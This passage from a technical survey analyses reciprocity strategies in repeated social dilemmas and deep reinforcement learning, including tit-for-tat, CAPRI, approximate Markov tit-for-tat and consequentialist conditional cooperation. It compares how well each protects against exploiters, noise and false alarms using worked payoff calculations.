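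Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, studies an agent that copies someone outside its own game. Alice sells apple juice and Bob sells orange juice for the same firm, in two markets with the same structure. Alice knows little about her market and copies Bob's last action. Ueda proves that she is guaranteed to do at least as well as Bob in the long run only if her payoff depends solely on her own actions, a condition Ueda calls "almost nonsense". The running example shows why the condition has to be so strict. If Bob's rival always cooperates and Alice's always defects, Bob may well cooperate and get 0.75 per round. Alice copies him and gets 0, which is also below her security value of 0.25.

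Tit-for-tat therefore protects its player by copying the opponent that player is facing. If the opponent defects, tit-for-tat defects against them in the next round, whereas Alice's copied moves give her rival no reason to stop defecting.

### Whether two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium

A limit on losses doesn't tell us whether a partner has any reason to cooperate. When the running example has no fixed end, cooperating with grim trigger is at least as good as constantly defecting on it if the partner's discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 1/3. The same holds against tit-for-tat, which answers both courses of play with the same moves. But tit-for-tat also forgives, so the partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating. Because tit-for-tat remembers only the last move, this is the only other course worth checking, and cooperation is at least as good when

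$$\frac{0.75}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which again works out as $\gamma \ge 1/3$. (The two thresholds coincide because of the numbers in this game. In general they are (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), and the larger one decides.) A second tit-for-tat player cooperates all the way through, so it gets the highest payoff available. Each tit-for-tat player is then a best response to the other, and together they form a Nash equilibrium.

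Tit-for-tat against itself stops being an equilibrium when the last round is known, because each player then does best to defect at the end. But *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that a player must keep count of the rounds to time that defection. If using memory lowers a player's payoff, tit-for-tat against itself can be an equilibrium again in a long enough game. Even when players do defect in the last round, the damage is small. In a 100-round example from *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points per round, so each has 297 points before the last-round defection, nearly three times what constant defection would have earned.

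*A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017) shows that the equilibrium between two tit-for-tat players is also not subgame-perfect. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each player's strategy is still a best response after any history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. If one tit-for-tat player somehow defects once, the two take turns defecting forever, each punishing the other's last defection.

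In the running example, the player who has just suffered the defection can follow tit-for-tat and get 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., or keep cooperating and get 0.75 in every round. Cooperating is better whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/3. Below 1/3, the pair was not in equilibrium to begin with, and all the options tie only at exactly 1/3. So a patient player who could reconsider would never carry out tit-for-tat's threat against another tit-for-tat player. The threat works because the agent follows its rule regardless, which is easier to arrange for a program than for a person.

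Ueda calls tit-for-tat a cooperative Nash equilibrium strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is correct by Lerer and Peysakhovich's own definitions. Lerer and Peysakhovich nevertheless say that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. They define a policy as a best response if no other policy does better from any point that play actually reaches, and two policies as a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. Against tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat produce the same moves and the same payoff, so both are best responses.

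Their remark is correct for Markov perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion they also define, which requires each policy to be a best response even in situations that play never reaches. After a stray defection, a sufficiently patient partner does better by cooperating unconditionally than by defecting in return.

Tit-for-tat ties with unconditional cooperation, and Murase and Baek (2020) explain in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* that when unconditional cooperators earn as much as the reciprocators around them, their numbers can increase by chance. Defectors can then easily exploit the population.

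### Errors and forgiveness

Stray defections matter because real agents make mistakes. Suppose that each player's intended move comes out wrong with a small probability $e$, independently in every round, and let $c$ be the long-run share of rounds in which a player cooperates. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each cooperates if its partner has just cooperated and it makes no error, or if its partner has just defected and it does make one. So

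$$c = (1-e)\,c + e\,(1-c),$$

and the only solution is $c = 1/2$. In the running example, T + S equals R + P, so the average payoff with a copy works out as $0.25 + 0.5c$. Errors therefore cut it from 0.75 to 0.5. The size of $e$ makes no difference to this figure, only to how soon the players approach it. With errors in 1% of moves, two tit-for-tat players expect about 61 points each over the first 100 rounds instead of 75.

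Lerer and Peysakhovich list error correction among tit-for-tat's strengths because it returns to cooperation after an accidental defection. This is true if the partner does not retaliate in turn. Another tit-for-tat player does retaliate, and the two then take turns defecting until a second error, which is as likely to leave them both defecting as both cooperating. This is one reason to expect tit-for-tat to do poorly in noisy tournaments, such as the rerun in which Knight and colleagues found that it dropped out of the top ten.

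Observation errors also undermine the guarantees against a hostile opponent. If tit-for-tat misreads 1% of a constant defector's moves as cooperation, it wrongly cooperates about once every 100 rounds. Each time, it loses another 0.25 points and falls another point behind the defector. Both losses are small, but neither has a fixed limit any more. Ueda notes that tit-for-tat generally stops equalising the two players' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma when there are observation errors.

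Generous tit-for-tat is one of two well-known rules that restore cooperation between cooperative players after retaliation begins. It answers cooperation with cooperation, but after a defection it still cooperates with some probability $q$. When two such players fall into alternating retaliation, the one whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates instead with probability $q$ in each round, so the retaliation lasts about $1/q$ rounds on average, or 10 rounds if $q$ is 0.1.

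Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S. If two players both use this rule and one defects by mistake, the victim switches to defection and the offender keeps defecting. Both then get P, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

The next table compares these rules in the running example, using values calculated from their definitions. The second column assumes errors in 1% of moves, and the other two assume none.

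| Rule | Long-run average with a copy | Total against a constant defector, 100 rounds | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 24.75 | 25.75 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.1 | 0.71 | 22.3 | 33.2 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.74 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Always cooperate | 0.75 | 0 | 100 |

Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses only once, but forgiveness makes the loss recur. Generous tit-for-tat loses an average of $0.25q$ per round, so a designer who allows a loss of 0.01 per round can set $q$ no higher than 4%, and a feud then lasts about 25 rounds. Win-stay-lose-shift has no parameter for limiting the loss. Every round against a constant defector counts as losing, so it switches actions each time, cooperates in half the rounds, and averages 0.125, half its security value. The defector's lead over both rules also keeps growing, so neither is unbeatable.

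A patient, self-interested partner has no reason to take advantage of this in the running example. Constant defection against generous tit-for-tat earns $0.25 + 0.75q$ per round, which is less than the 0.75 from cooperating when $q$ is below 2/3. Against win-stay-lose-shift it earns 0.625. With the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments, however, constant defection against win-stay-lose-shift earns as much as mutual cooperation, because it alternates between 5 and 1 and so averages 3.

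*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reaches a matching conclusion about whole populations. Win-stay-lose-shift can resist displacement by other strategies only if the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost and errors are rare enough. When players move in turn instead of simultaneously, those who remember only one round must randomise to sustain full cooperation stably.

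Murase and Baek note that an agent must forgive a partner's mistakes and punish its malice without being able to tell them apart. They look for rules that do both, which they call friendly rivals. Such a rule must restore full cooperation with a copy of itself as errors become very rare, and in error-free play no opponent may get a higher long-run average payoff than it does. No rule that remembers only one round qualifies. Of the 65,536 deterministic rules that remember two rounds, 8 do. A supercomputer search of the rules that remember three rounds found about 7 trillion, or about one in 2.6 million.

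One of these, CAPRI, is named for its five instructions (cooperate, accept, punish, recover, defect otherwise). It punishes a defection from mutual cooperation exactly once. If CAPRI itself defects by mistake, it accepts one round of punishment and keeps cooperating. It also leaves mutual defection if either player cooperates. In any other situation it defects. CAPRI remembers three rounds, which lets it tell an opponent who accepts punishment from one who doesn't. With only two rounds of memory, an opponent could repeatedly exploit its rules for recovering from a mistake. Against a constant defector in the running example, CAPRI scores 24.75 points, the same as tit-for-tat.

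In games where T + S is at least 2P, a player that no opponent outscores in the long run also averages at least P, by the same pairing of S and T rounds as before. CAPRI is therefore both safe in the long run and able to recover from errors in these games. In the game with P = 0.6, it is not safe in the long run. An adversary can wait until both players are defecting and then cooperate once. CAPRI defects in that round and gets 1, then cooperates in response and gets 0 because the adversary has gone back to defecting. Three rounds of mutual defection follow, and then the adversary can repeat the cycle. CAPRI earns 2.8 points per five-round cycle, or 0.56 per round, while constant defection would have secured 0.6.

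## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat: reciprocity carried into deep reinforcement learning

In the game Coins, no single move means "defect", so an agent can't reciprocate by copying moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich built approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) to reciprocate with whole policies. It cooperates until its partner has gained too much by deviating, plays selfishly for a limited time, and then cooperates again. They describe it as "robust against defectors", and in their experiments it lost far less to selfish opponents than an unconditional cooperator did. But it lacks tit-for-tat's limit on total losses, and some opponents never trigger its retaliation.

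### From two policies to a punishment

Both policies come from self-play. For the selfish policy, each copy learns from its own rewards, and for the cooperative policy, each learns from the sum of both players' rewards. During play, amTFT only chooses which of the two policies to follow and learns nothing further.

That choice depends on the debit, which is the partner's estimated gain from deviating. Suppose that in state $s$ the partner takes action $a$, where the cooperative policy would have taken $a^C$. The debit for that step is

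$$d = Q^{CC}(s, a) - Q^{CC}(s, a^C),$$

where $Q^{CC}$ is the partner's total future reward if it takes the given action now and both players follow the cooperative policy from the next step on. The agent estimates the two terms by simulating how the game might continue, in what are called rollouts, and averaging the partner's rewards. So it has to know the partner's reward function and needs a working model of the game.

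The agent keeps a running total of these debits and cooperates as long as the total stays at or below a threshold. The threshold allows for noise in the estimates. Once the total passes it, the agent works out how long to punish, by finding the smallest number of steps $k$ for which

$$V^{CC}(s) - V^{D_kC}(s) > \alpha\, d.$$

Here $d$ is the accumulated debit, $V^{CC}$ is what the partner would earn if both players cooperated from now on, and $V^{D_kC}$ is what it would earn if both played selfishly for $k$ steps and then cooperated. The multiplier $\alpha$ is greater than 1, so the partner loses more from the punishment than it gained by deviating. After $k$ steps the agent resets the debit to zero and goes back to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

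(The paper prints this inequality with its sign reversed. Its pseudocode also multiplies $\alpha$ by the threshold, where the text multiplies it by the debit. With a threshold of 0, the pseudocode would make every punishment one step long however much the partner had gained. Under the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments, a constant defector would then alternate between 5 and 1 and average 3, as much as it would get by cooperating. The text's rule with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives two rounds of punishment, which brings the defector's average down to 2.33.)

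### A theorem about the partner

Under certain assumptions, a partner facing this agent can't do better than to cooperate for as long as the agent does (Theorem 1 in the paper).

Cooperative policies must be exchangeable, meaning any cooperative policy for one player works equally well with any cooperative policy for the other. This excludes games in which two cooperative players can still clash, like drivers who each keep to a different side of the road. The selfish policy must also work as a punishment of any length. If the agent plays it for $k$ steps and then cooperates, doing the same must be a best response for the partner. Chicken breaks this condition, because a driver facing someone who goes straight does better to swerve. Finally, the agent must know the exact values in the two formulas above.

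The proof assumes that during a punishment, the partner can do no better than play selfishly until it ends. During cooperation, a deviation gains the partner $d$ but triggers a punishment that reduces its payoff by more than $\alpha d$, so the partner ends up worse off. Two such agents that start out cooperating therefore have no reason to stop.

This is an incentive property, and it puts no limit on what the agent loses if the partner does something else.

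### Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins and in the Pong Player's Dilemma, a modified version of the Atari game Pong that the agents had to learn from raw pixels. Whoever scores gets 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the players' total payoff is highest when nobody scores.

They used three measures. The first is the agent's score with a copy of itself. The second, safety, is the agent's score against a selfish opponent minus what a selfish agent would have scored in its place. The third, the incentive score, is how much more a partner scores against the agent by cooperating than by playing selfishly.

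On safety, the unconditional cooperator scored −58 in Coins and −18 in Pong, while amTFT scored −16 and −1. The amTFT agent also did well with copies of itself. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls amTFT's cooperation in Coins near-perfect and reports that the paper's own reciprocating agents did not match it.

So in Coins, reciprocity removed almost three quarters of the loss. The remaining loss is still large for this game. Two selfish agents averaged 2 points each, so amTFT must have averaged about −14 against a selfish opponent, and it would have done better by being selfish from the start. The 2-point baseline is what one trained selfish agent gets against another, not the security value, because nobody trained an opponent to do as much damage as possible.

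For Pong, the paper's main results give amTFT a safety score of −1 and an incentive score of 2.5, but the payoffs in its appendix imply −4 and 0. If the appendix is right, a partner gained nothing on average by cooperating with amTFT.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested whether the incentive is strong enough to learn from. They retrained a selfish learner in Coins with amTFT as its fixed partner, and it learned to cooperate. The same attempt in Pong failed. An incentive score of 0 would be enough to explain that failure, though a learner can fail for many other reasons, especially when it works from pixels.

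### What a constant defector can take

According to a footnote in the paper, amTFT will be exploited infinitely often in an infinitely long game, because it tries cooperating again after every punishment. The paper doesn't give a figure for the loss, but the running example does.

With a threshold of 0, $\alpha$ = 1.5 and no discounting, a partner who defects on a cooperating agent gets 1 instead of 0.75, so the debit is 0.25. Each round of mutual defection gives the partner 0.5 less than mutual cooperation would. The punishment has to reduce the partner's payoff by more than 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so one round is enough and $k$ is 1.

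Against a constant defector, the agent then alternates between cooperating and defecting. It gets 0 when it cooperates and 0.25 when it defects, so it finishes 100 rounds with 12.5 points, half of the 25 it could have secured by always defecting. The defector gets 1 and 0.25 in turn, an average of 0.625 per round, when it would have earned 0.75 by cooperating. Defecting therefore lowers the opponent's own payoff, as the theorem says, but the agent still loses points.

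An adversary does the most harm to the agent by always defecting, because defection is the most harmful reply whether the agent cooperates or defects. The shortfall is 0.125 per round, so the total grows for as long as the game lasts.

Roman and colleagues describe amTFT as maintaining desirable properties of tit-for-tat, but it does not keep the one-round limit on losses. This is because amTFT returns to cooperating on a schedule, whereas tit-for-tat waits until the other player has cooperated.

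### Longer punishments and false alarms

The obvious fix is a larger $\alpha$. In this example $k$ is the smallest whole number above $\alpha/2$, and a constant defector goes unpunished in one round out of every $k + 1$. The next table follows from the definitions and doesn't appear in the paper. Its last column assumes that the agent mistakes one cooperative move in 100 for a defection, and that the partner then defects until the punishment ends, when both return to cooperation.

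| Punishment length | $\alpha$ | Agent's total against a constant defector, 100 rounds | Defector's total | Agent's long-run average with a cooperative partner, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 | 40 | 0.731 |
| 9 | 17 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 0.709 |
| 24 | 47 | 24 | 28 | 0.653 |
| For ever | – | 24.75 | 25.75 | 0.250 |

*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) argues, for a different class of games, that retaliation must be strong enough to pose a threat but not so strong that it makes returning to cooperation hard. Moderate punishment lengths seem to work well here. Lengthening punishment from 1 round to 9 recovers 10 of the 12.5 points lost to a defector, but loses less than 0.04 per round with a cooperator.

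That calculation is too optimistic when the partner is another amTFT agent. If both have a threshold of 0 and $k = 1$, one mistaken punishment makes them take turns punishing each other forever, as two tit-for-tat players do after an accidental defection. Longer punishments make this worse because they overlap. With $k = 9$, both agents defect in eight of every ten rounds and each exploits the other in one, so each averages 0.3. A threshold above 0 can prevent this if it is high enough that neither agent retaliates against the other's mistaken punishment.

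The last row of the table is grim trigger. Lerer and Peysakhovich compare their agent with a version of it that they trace to *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012). That paper's algorithm takes a two-player Markov game that the players will repeat indefinitely and computes the egalitarian bargaining solution, which DiGiovanni and Tewari also use as their fair outcome. It also computes an "attack" strategy for each player that holds the other down to its security value. The players follow the agreed outcome under threat of these attacks.

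Grim trigger limits the agent's total loss in the running example to 0.25, as tit-for-tat does, but one false alarm ends cooperation for good. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% per round, the agent and its partner can expect about 63 cooperative rounds in the first 100, and about 57 points each instead of 75. The longer they play, the closer their average score per round falls to 0.25. False alarms are a serious risk for an agent that estimates debits with neural networks and simulations, but only a small one for an algorithm that computes its strategies exactly from a known game.

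The footnote in the amTFT paper suggests increasing $\alpha$ with every punishment as a compromise. Suppose the punishments in the running example last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. A constant defector then gets only seven free rounds in 100, and the agent finishes with 23.25. Each doubling of the match's length adds roughly one free round, so the total loss still has no limit, but the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If each punishment is only one round longer than the last, the defector gets 13 free rounds and the agent finishes with 21.75.

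Growing punishments make the agent safe in the long run, but if they never shrink, they bring back grim trigger's problem. With a false alarm about every 100 cooperative rounds, the eighth punishment lasts 128 rounds, and from then on the players spend more time punishing than cooperating.

A designer could let the punishments shrink again after a spell of mutual cooperation, which seems to work well in this game. Each round of mutual cooperation earns the agent 0.5 more than its security value, enough to offset the losses from two rounds of exploitation. If ten rounds of mutual cooperation reset the punishment to its shortest length, an adversary has to let the agent gain 5 points to get the reset, and can then take back at most 1.75 in a 100-round match. Occasional false alarms would do little damage, because the partners would usually complete ten cooperative rounds before the next one.

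A little experimental evidence suggests that firmness and forgiveness can be combined. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests a graded tit-for-tat with an adjustable response. Letting the response adapt to the partner improved safety and incentives but slightly reduced efficiency. Adding some random forgiveness restored the efficiency without reducing safety. These results are averages over only three runs, and the agents received accurate information about how cooperative the others were. When the agents had to detect cooperation for themselves, both safety and incentives got worse.

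### Harm that earns the partner nothing

Everything so far assumes that the agent detects when a partner harms it, but the debit measures the partner's gain, not the agent's own loss.

In the Stag Hunt, amTFT never punishes a partner who always hunts hares. When the agent hunts the stag, the partner gets 0.75 but would have got 1 by joining in, so the debit is −0.25 each round and the total never rises above the threshold. Over 100 rounds, the agent hunts alone and gets 0 points, where tit-for-tat would have got 24.75. No choice of $\alpha$ changes this, because the punishment never starts.

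This calculation isn't in the paper either, and Lerer and Peysakhovich could fairly object that they didn't design the agent for such games. They reserve the term "social dilemma" for games in which cooperative policies are not in equilibrium, which excludes the Stag Hunt. But the problem also arises in a Prisoner's Dilemma with one extra move that lets the partner sabotage the agent. Suppose that sabotaging a cooperator gives the partner 0.75, the same as cooperating, and leaves the agent with 0. The debit is then exactly 0, so a saboteur can keep the agent at 0 indefinitely while collecting the full reward for cooperation.

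The theorem still holds despite all of this. A self-interested partner gains nothing by sabotage, so it has no reason to try it. That is somewhat reassuring if the partner cares only about the reward function the agent knows. But the car company that profits when its rival's cars look slow makes that profit outside the game, so the debit doesn't include it.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found the same blind spot without any hostile player. They reimplemented amTFT and let its cooperative policy maximise something other than the sum of rewards. In one of their games, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B they get 4 and 1, if both choose S they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. An agent that maximises the total insists on B, and an agent that dislikes inequality insists on S. Each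 is cooperative by its own standard, but their policies aren't exchangeable. Neither profits from a mismatch, so amTFT doesn't count it as defection, and the mismatches can continue indefinitely. By randomising, the players could have guaranteed themselves averages of 4/3 and 2/3 per round.

The opposite mistake occurred in their variant of Coins, where the policy with the highest total favours one player and a fairer policy lets the other player occasionally take an extra coin. amTFT agents treated some of these moves as defection and punished them. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable result, two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82. When the second player preferred the fairer policy instead, the pair scored 0.12. When the preferences were swapped between the two roles, the pair scored 0.92, so the clash depended on which player had which preference.

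Stastny and colleagues let the agent change which policy it counts as cooperative when it detects such a disagreement. An agent that accepted either policy scored 0.91 with a copy of itself. But a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility too, by insisting on the policy it prefers. The agent then loses part of its fair share, even if it never falls below its security value.

The debit is an imperfect safety measure because the partner's gain gives only a lower bound on the agent's loss. An exact cooperative policy maximises the sum of rewards, so when the partner gains by deviating, the agent must lose at least as much, and it can lose far more. In Coins the agent loses twice what the partner gains. If it lost 100 times as much, a threshold of 1 point of gain would allow 100 points of damage before the agent reacted.

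Agents could measure their own losses instead. Eccles and colleagues train a network to predict how each of the partner's actions changes the agent's own future reward, a quantity they call niceness. Hunting hares or sabotage would count as unfriendly on that measure, regardless of what the partner gained. The network needs access to the partner's states and actions, but not the partner's rewards. The method also assumes that the two players are in symmetric positions, because the agent uses the same network to judge its own niceness.

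### Errors in the estimated debit

Lerer and Peysakhovich use a running total and a threshold because a single estimate is unreliable. This handles isolated errors, but errors still accumulate in the total. Suppose the partner cooperates perfectly and each estimate is off by a random amount averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The running total is then a random walk. With a threshold of 1, about half of all agents would raise a false alarm within roughly 220 steps. Doubling the threshold would quadruple that time.

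A higher threshold also lets opponents exploit the agent more before it punishes them. With a threshold of 1 in the running example, a constant defector's total passes the threshold only on the fifth defection, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ the agent then punishes for four rounds. The agent finishes 100 rounds with 11 points, compared with 12.5 when the threshold was 0. An exploiter that defected four times, just reaching the threshold, and then always cooperated would gain 1 point and never be punished.

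Systematic errors are harder to deal with. The agent calculates the debit by comparing the partner's move with the move its own cooperative policy would have made. If the partner is better at the game, for example at finding short routes to its own coins, its moves will be worth more than the predicted ones, and the agent will mistake the partner's skill for defection. This can't happen with an exact cooperative policy, which would already include any move that helps the partner without hurting the agent.

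Stastny and colleagues met the noise problem in practice. Long rollouts made their debits so variable that the agent kept detecting defections that hadn't happened. So they stopped using rollouts for the debit and compared only the immediate rewards of the partner's actual move and the simulated cooperative one. (They kept rollouts of 20 steps for setting the length of the punishment.)

In Coins this loses little, because a player who takes a coin is rewarded immediately, but in a game like Gathering it would lose nearly everything, because the benefit of firing the beam comes only later. A debit based on immediate rewards would be 0 for each shot, and eating the apples once the rival is out of the game would not look like defection either. To connect the shot with the apples, an agent needs long rollouts, which are noisy.

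Another approach is to recognise defection by what it looks like. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) trains a network on examples of full cooperation and full defection, then uses its output as a measure of the partner's degree of cooperation. The paper reports accurate detection for partners whose cooperation varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A network like this might detect harm that brings no gain if the harm resembles the defection in the training examples, but there is no guarantee that an adversary's behaviour will.

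A graded estimate also allows a graded response, which amTFT can't give. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that an agent with only two policies can't respond appropriately to a partner who cooperates partially, and proposes that agents roughly mirror the partner's degree of cooperation. Eccles and colleagues raise a similar objection, but also suggest that amTFT did better than their agents in Coins because its responses were extreme and precise. Having only two policies may be an advantage where full cooperation and full defection are both easy to learn in advance.

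### Damage that can't be undone

In a repeated matrix game, every round starts afresh, so the agent can always return to its security value by defecting. In a Markov game, one move can change every later state, and amTFT reacts only after the partner has acted, when it may be too late to recover that value.

Suppose two fleets share a fishery, and each earns 1 per step as long as both fish moderately. With a discount factor of 0.99, that future is worth 100 to each. Either fleet can instead take the whole stock at once, which earns it 150 and leaves nothing for later. Moderation is the cooperative policy, since it is worth 200 in total, but a fleet gains 50 by stripping the fishery. To make that unprofitable, amTFT would have to reduce the fleet's later earnings by more than 50, which is impossible because the fleet now earns nothing whether the agent cooperates or not. The theorem does not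 cover this case, and both the incentive property and safety fail.

In less extreme cases, punishment is weaker but still has some effect. If a deviation halves the future value of cooperation, each step of punishment may reduce the partner's payoff by only half as much, so the agent has to punish for about twice as long, and the damage also lowers its own payoff in the meantime.

Munoz de Cote and Littman avoid the problem by assuming that players return to the same starting state at the beginning of every repetition, so a player who ruins one round can be punished in the next. They also judge strategies by average payoff over infinitely many rounds, so a loss in any single round doesn't affect the average. If a fishery doesn't restock itself, or two cars have already collided, there is no new round in which to carry out the punishment.

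## Reciprocity when actions are hidden or there are more than two players

Tit-for-tat and amTFT respond to the partner's moves, so the agent has to see those moves. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a game, Fishery, in which it can't. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if they are left alone they swim to the other side and mature, and are then worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other player. An agent can't see whether its partner does this, but it can see how many mature fish arrive.

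Peysakhovich and Lerer, who also designed amTFT, therefore built an agent that reacts only to its own past rewards. They call the method consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC).

### The threshold rule

As with amTFT, self-play supplies a cooperative policy and a selfish one. Let $\rho_{CC}$ be the agent's average reward per step when both players cooperate, and $\rho_{CD}$ its average when it cooperates with a selfish partner. The threshold is

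$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. (It has nothing to do with amTFT's multiplier.) The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above $\theta$ and plays selfishly otherwise. In the running example, $\rho_{CC}$ is 0.75 and $\rho_{CD}$ is 0, so an $\alpha$ of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.7125.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run results. If the partner always cooperates, both players' average payoffs approach those of two cooperators. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average payoff below the threshold in the long run, the partner averages no more than it would if both played selfishly. In that case the agent plays selfishly from some point on, and the partner can do no better than to play selfishly too.

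The theorem assumes that any two policies settle into average rewards that don't depend on where the game started, which rules out a fishery that one fleet can permanently deplete. Cooperative policies must be exchangeable, as for amTFT. The selfish policies must form a Nash equilibrium that pays both players less than cooperation does. The theorem also assumes that an agent doesn't reduce its own reward by mixing some selfish play into its cooperation when its partner cooperates.

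A patient cheat can keep the agent just above the threshold, so that the second result does not apply. In the running example with $\alpha$ = 0.05, a partner can defect in slightly under 5% of rounds without provoking the agent. The partner then averages almost 0.7625, more than the 0.75 it would get by always cooperating, and the agent averages just over 0.7125. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the partner can defect almost half the time, and the averages are about 0.875 for the partner and 0.375 for the agent. Under this rule, the partner does better by cooperating than by defecting openly, but better still by cheating carefully. The agent then loses part of its fair share but stays above its security value of 0.25.

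### How close this comes to a guaranteed minimum

Peysakhovich and Lerer say that their rule gives no guarantee against adversaries in general. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, it does give one if the threshold is at least P, and the proof takes only a few lines. After the first round, the agent cooperates only when its total so far is at least P per round. One cooperative move can therefore leave it at most P − S short. While it is short it defects, which pays at least P whatever the partner does, so the shortfall can't grow. Over $n$ rounds,

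$$\text{total} \;\ge\; nP - (P - S).$$

Tit-for-tat has the same bound, but only in games where T + S ≥ 2P, a condition CCC doesn't need. In the earlier game with P = 0.6, an opponent that alternated between defecting and cooperating held tit-for-tat to 50 points over 100 rounds. In that game, CCC scores at least 59.4 against any opponent, as long as CCC's threshold is at least 0.6.

CCC also reacts to harm that brings the partner no gain. In the Stag Hunt, amTFT never punishes a partner who always hunts hares, so it ends 100 rounds with a payoff of 0. A CCC agent hunts the stag alone once, its average payoff falls to 0, and it hunts hares from then on, finishing with 24.75. An agent that tracks its own payoff comes closer to a guaranteed minimum than one that tracks its partner's gain, because the security value is a level of the agent's own payoff.

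The bound depends on the selfish policy being a safe fallback, which it may not be in Chicken. In the version used by Duersch and colleagues, the selfish policies can be a pair in which each driver goes straight half the time. This pair is an equilibrium worth 2 points per round to each driver, and all the theorem's assumptions hold. If the opponent always goes straight, the agent drops below its threshold, switches to the selfish policy and averages 0.5 points, half of the 1 point it could have secured by always swerving. The opponent averages 2, exactly what the theorem allows. Falling back on swerving would protect the agent, but it would give the opponent 4 points a round and so would not deter exploitation.

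In a larger Markov game, the bound would require a selfish policy that guarantees the security value from any state the partner can bring about. Self-play against another selfish learner doesn't establish that a policy does this.

### Bad luck and long memories

An agent that judges its partner by rewards can mistake bad luck for defection. Suppose each reward in the running example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. After $t$ rounds, the noise has typically moved the agent's total by $0.5\sqrt{t}$, while steady cooperation has put it $0.0375t$ above the threshold. The effect of cooperation exceeds the typical noise after about 178 rounds. Until then the agent will often punish a cooperating partner, but false alarms become rarer as the game goes on. With amTFT, false alarms become more of a problem in longer games, because errors in its running total eventually carry it across any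 fixed threshold.

Good luck can also hide a defector, though it seldom does in this example. A constant defector escapes notice only if luck lifts the agent's average from about 0.25 to above 0.7125, which is plausible only in the first few rounds. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected number of additional rounds in which the agent wrongly cooperates is less than one, however long the match. By contrast, tit-for-tat with a 1% chance of misreading a defection continues to cooperate by mistake for as long as it plays.

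The drawback is that early rounds affect the agent's behavior for a long time. Suppose a partner defects for the first 10 rounds and then cooperates for good. The agent has 2.25 points after those 10 rounds and needs to exploit the reformed partner for 17 more to bring its average back above 0.7125. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this repayment "giving flowers to apologize". Under tit-for-tat, one round of it would have been enough. Past cooperation also has a lasting effect. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner can defect 53 times in a row before the agent responds.

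For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer set the threshold by simulation. In Fishery, the threshold is 95% of the tenth percentile of the totals the agent would have by now in simulated cooperative games, plus 5% of its average total with a selfish partner. They trained 50 pairs of agents and played 1,000-step games. CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped selfish partners from fully exploiting them.

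They also compared CCC with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma and in a risky version of the game. In the risky version, when one player scores, the other has a 10% chance of losing 20 points instead of always losing 2, so the expected payoffs are the same. The table uses the three measures from the amTFT experiments.

| Game | Agent | Score with a copy | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
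| Pong | Always cooperative | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Always cooperative | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did at least as well as amTFT with much less computation. (The original amTFT paper gives conflicting figures. The amTFT safety score here is close to the −4 in that paper's appendix, and the incentive is close to the 2.5 in its main results, though the matches were of different lengths.) In risky Pong, CCC failed on both safety and incentive, and a partner earned 5.7 points more by being selfish. After a selfish partner scores ten times, there is still a 35% chance that the agent has lost no points, so 1,000 steps weren't enough for the agent to tell defection from luck. amTFT judges each move by its expected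 consequences, which were the same in both versions of the game.

All of these safety scores come from play against a trained selfish agent. Nobody trained an adversary against CCC, so the experiments show how it performs against one particular kind of exploiter.

### Who gets punished in a group

In a two-player game, if the agent's reward drops and bad luck isn't the reason, the other player must have caused it. In a larger group, the agent has to work out which player caused the drop (the attribution problem) and then find a way to punish that player alone, but often it can do neither.

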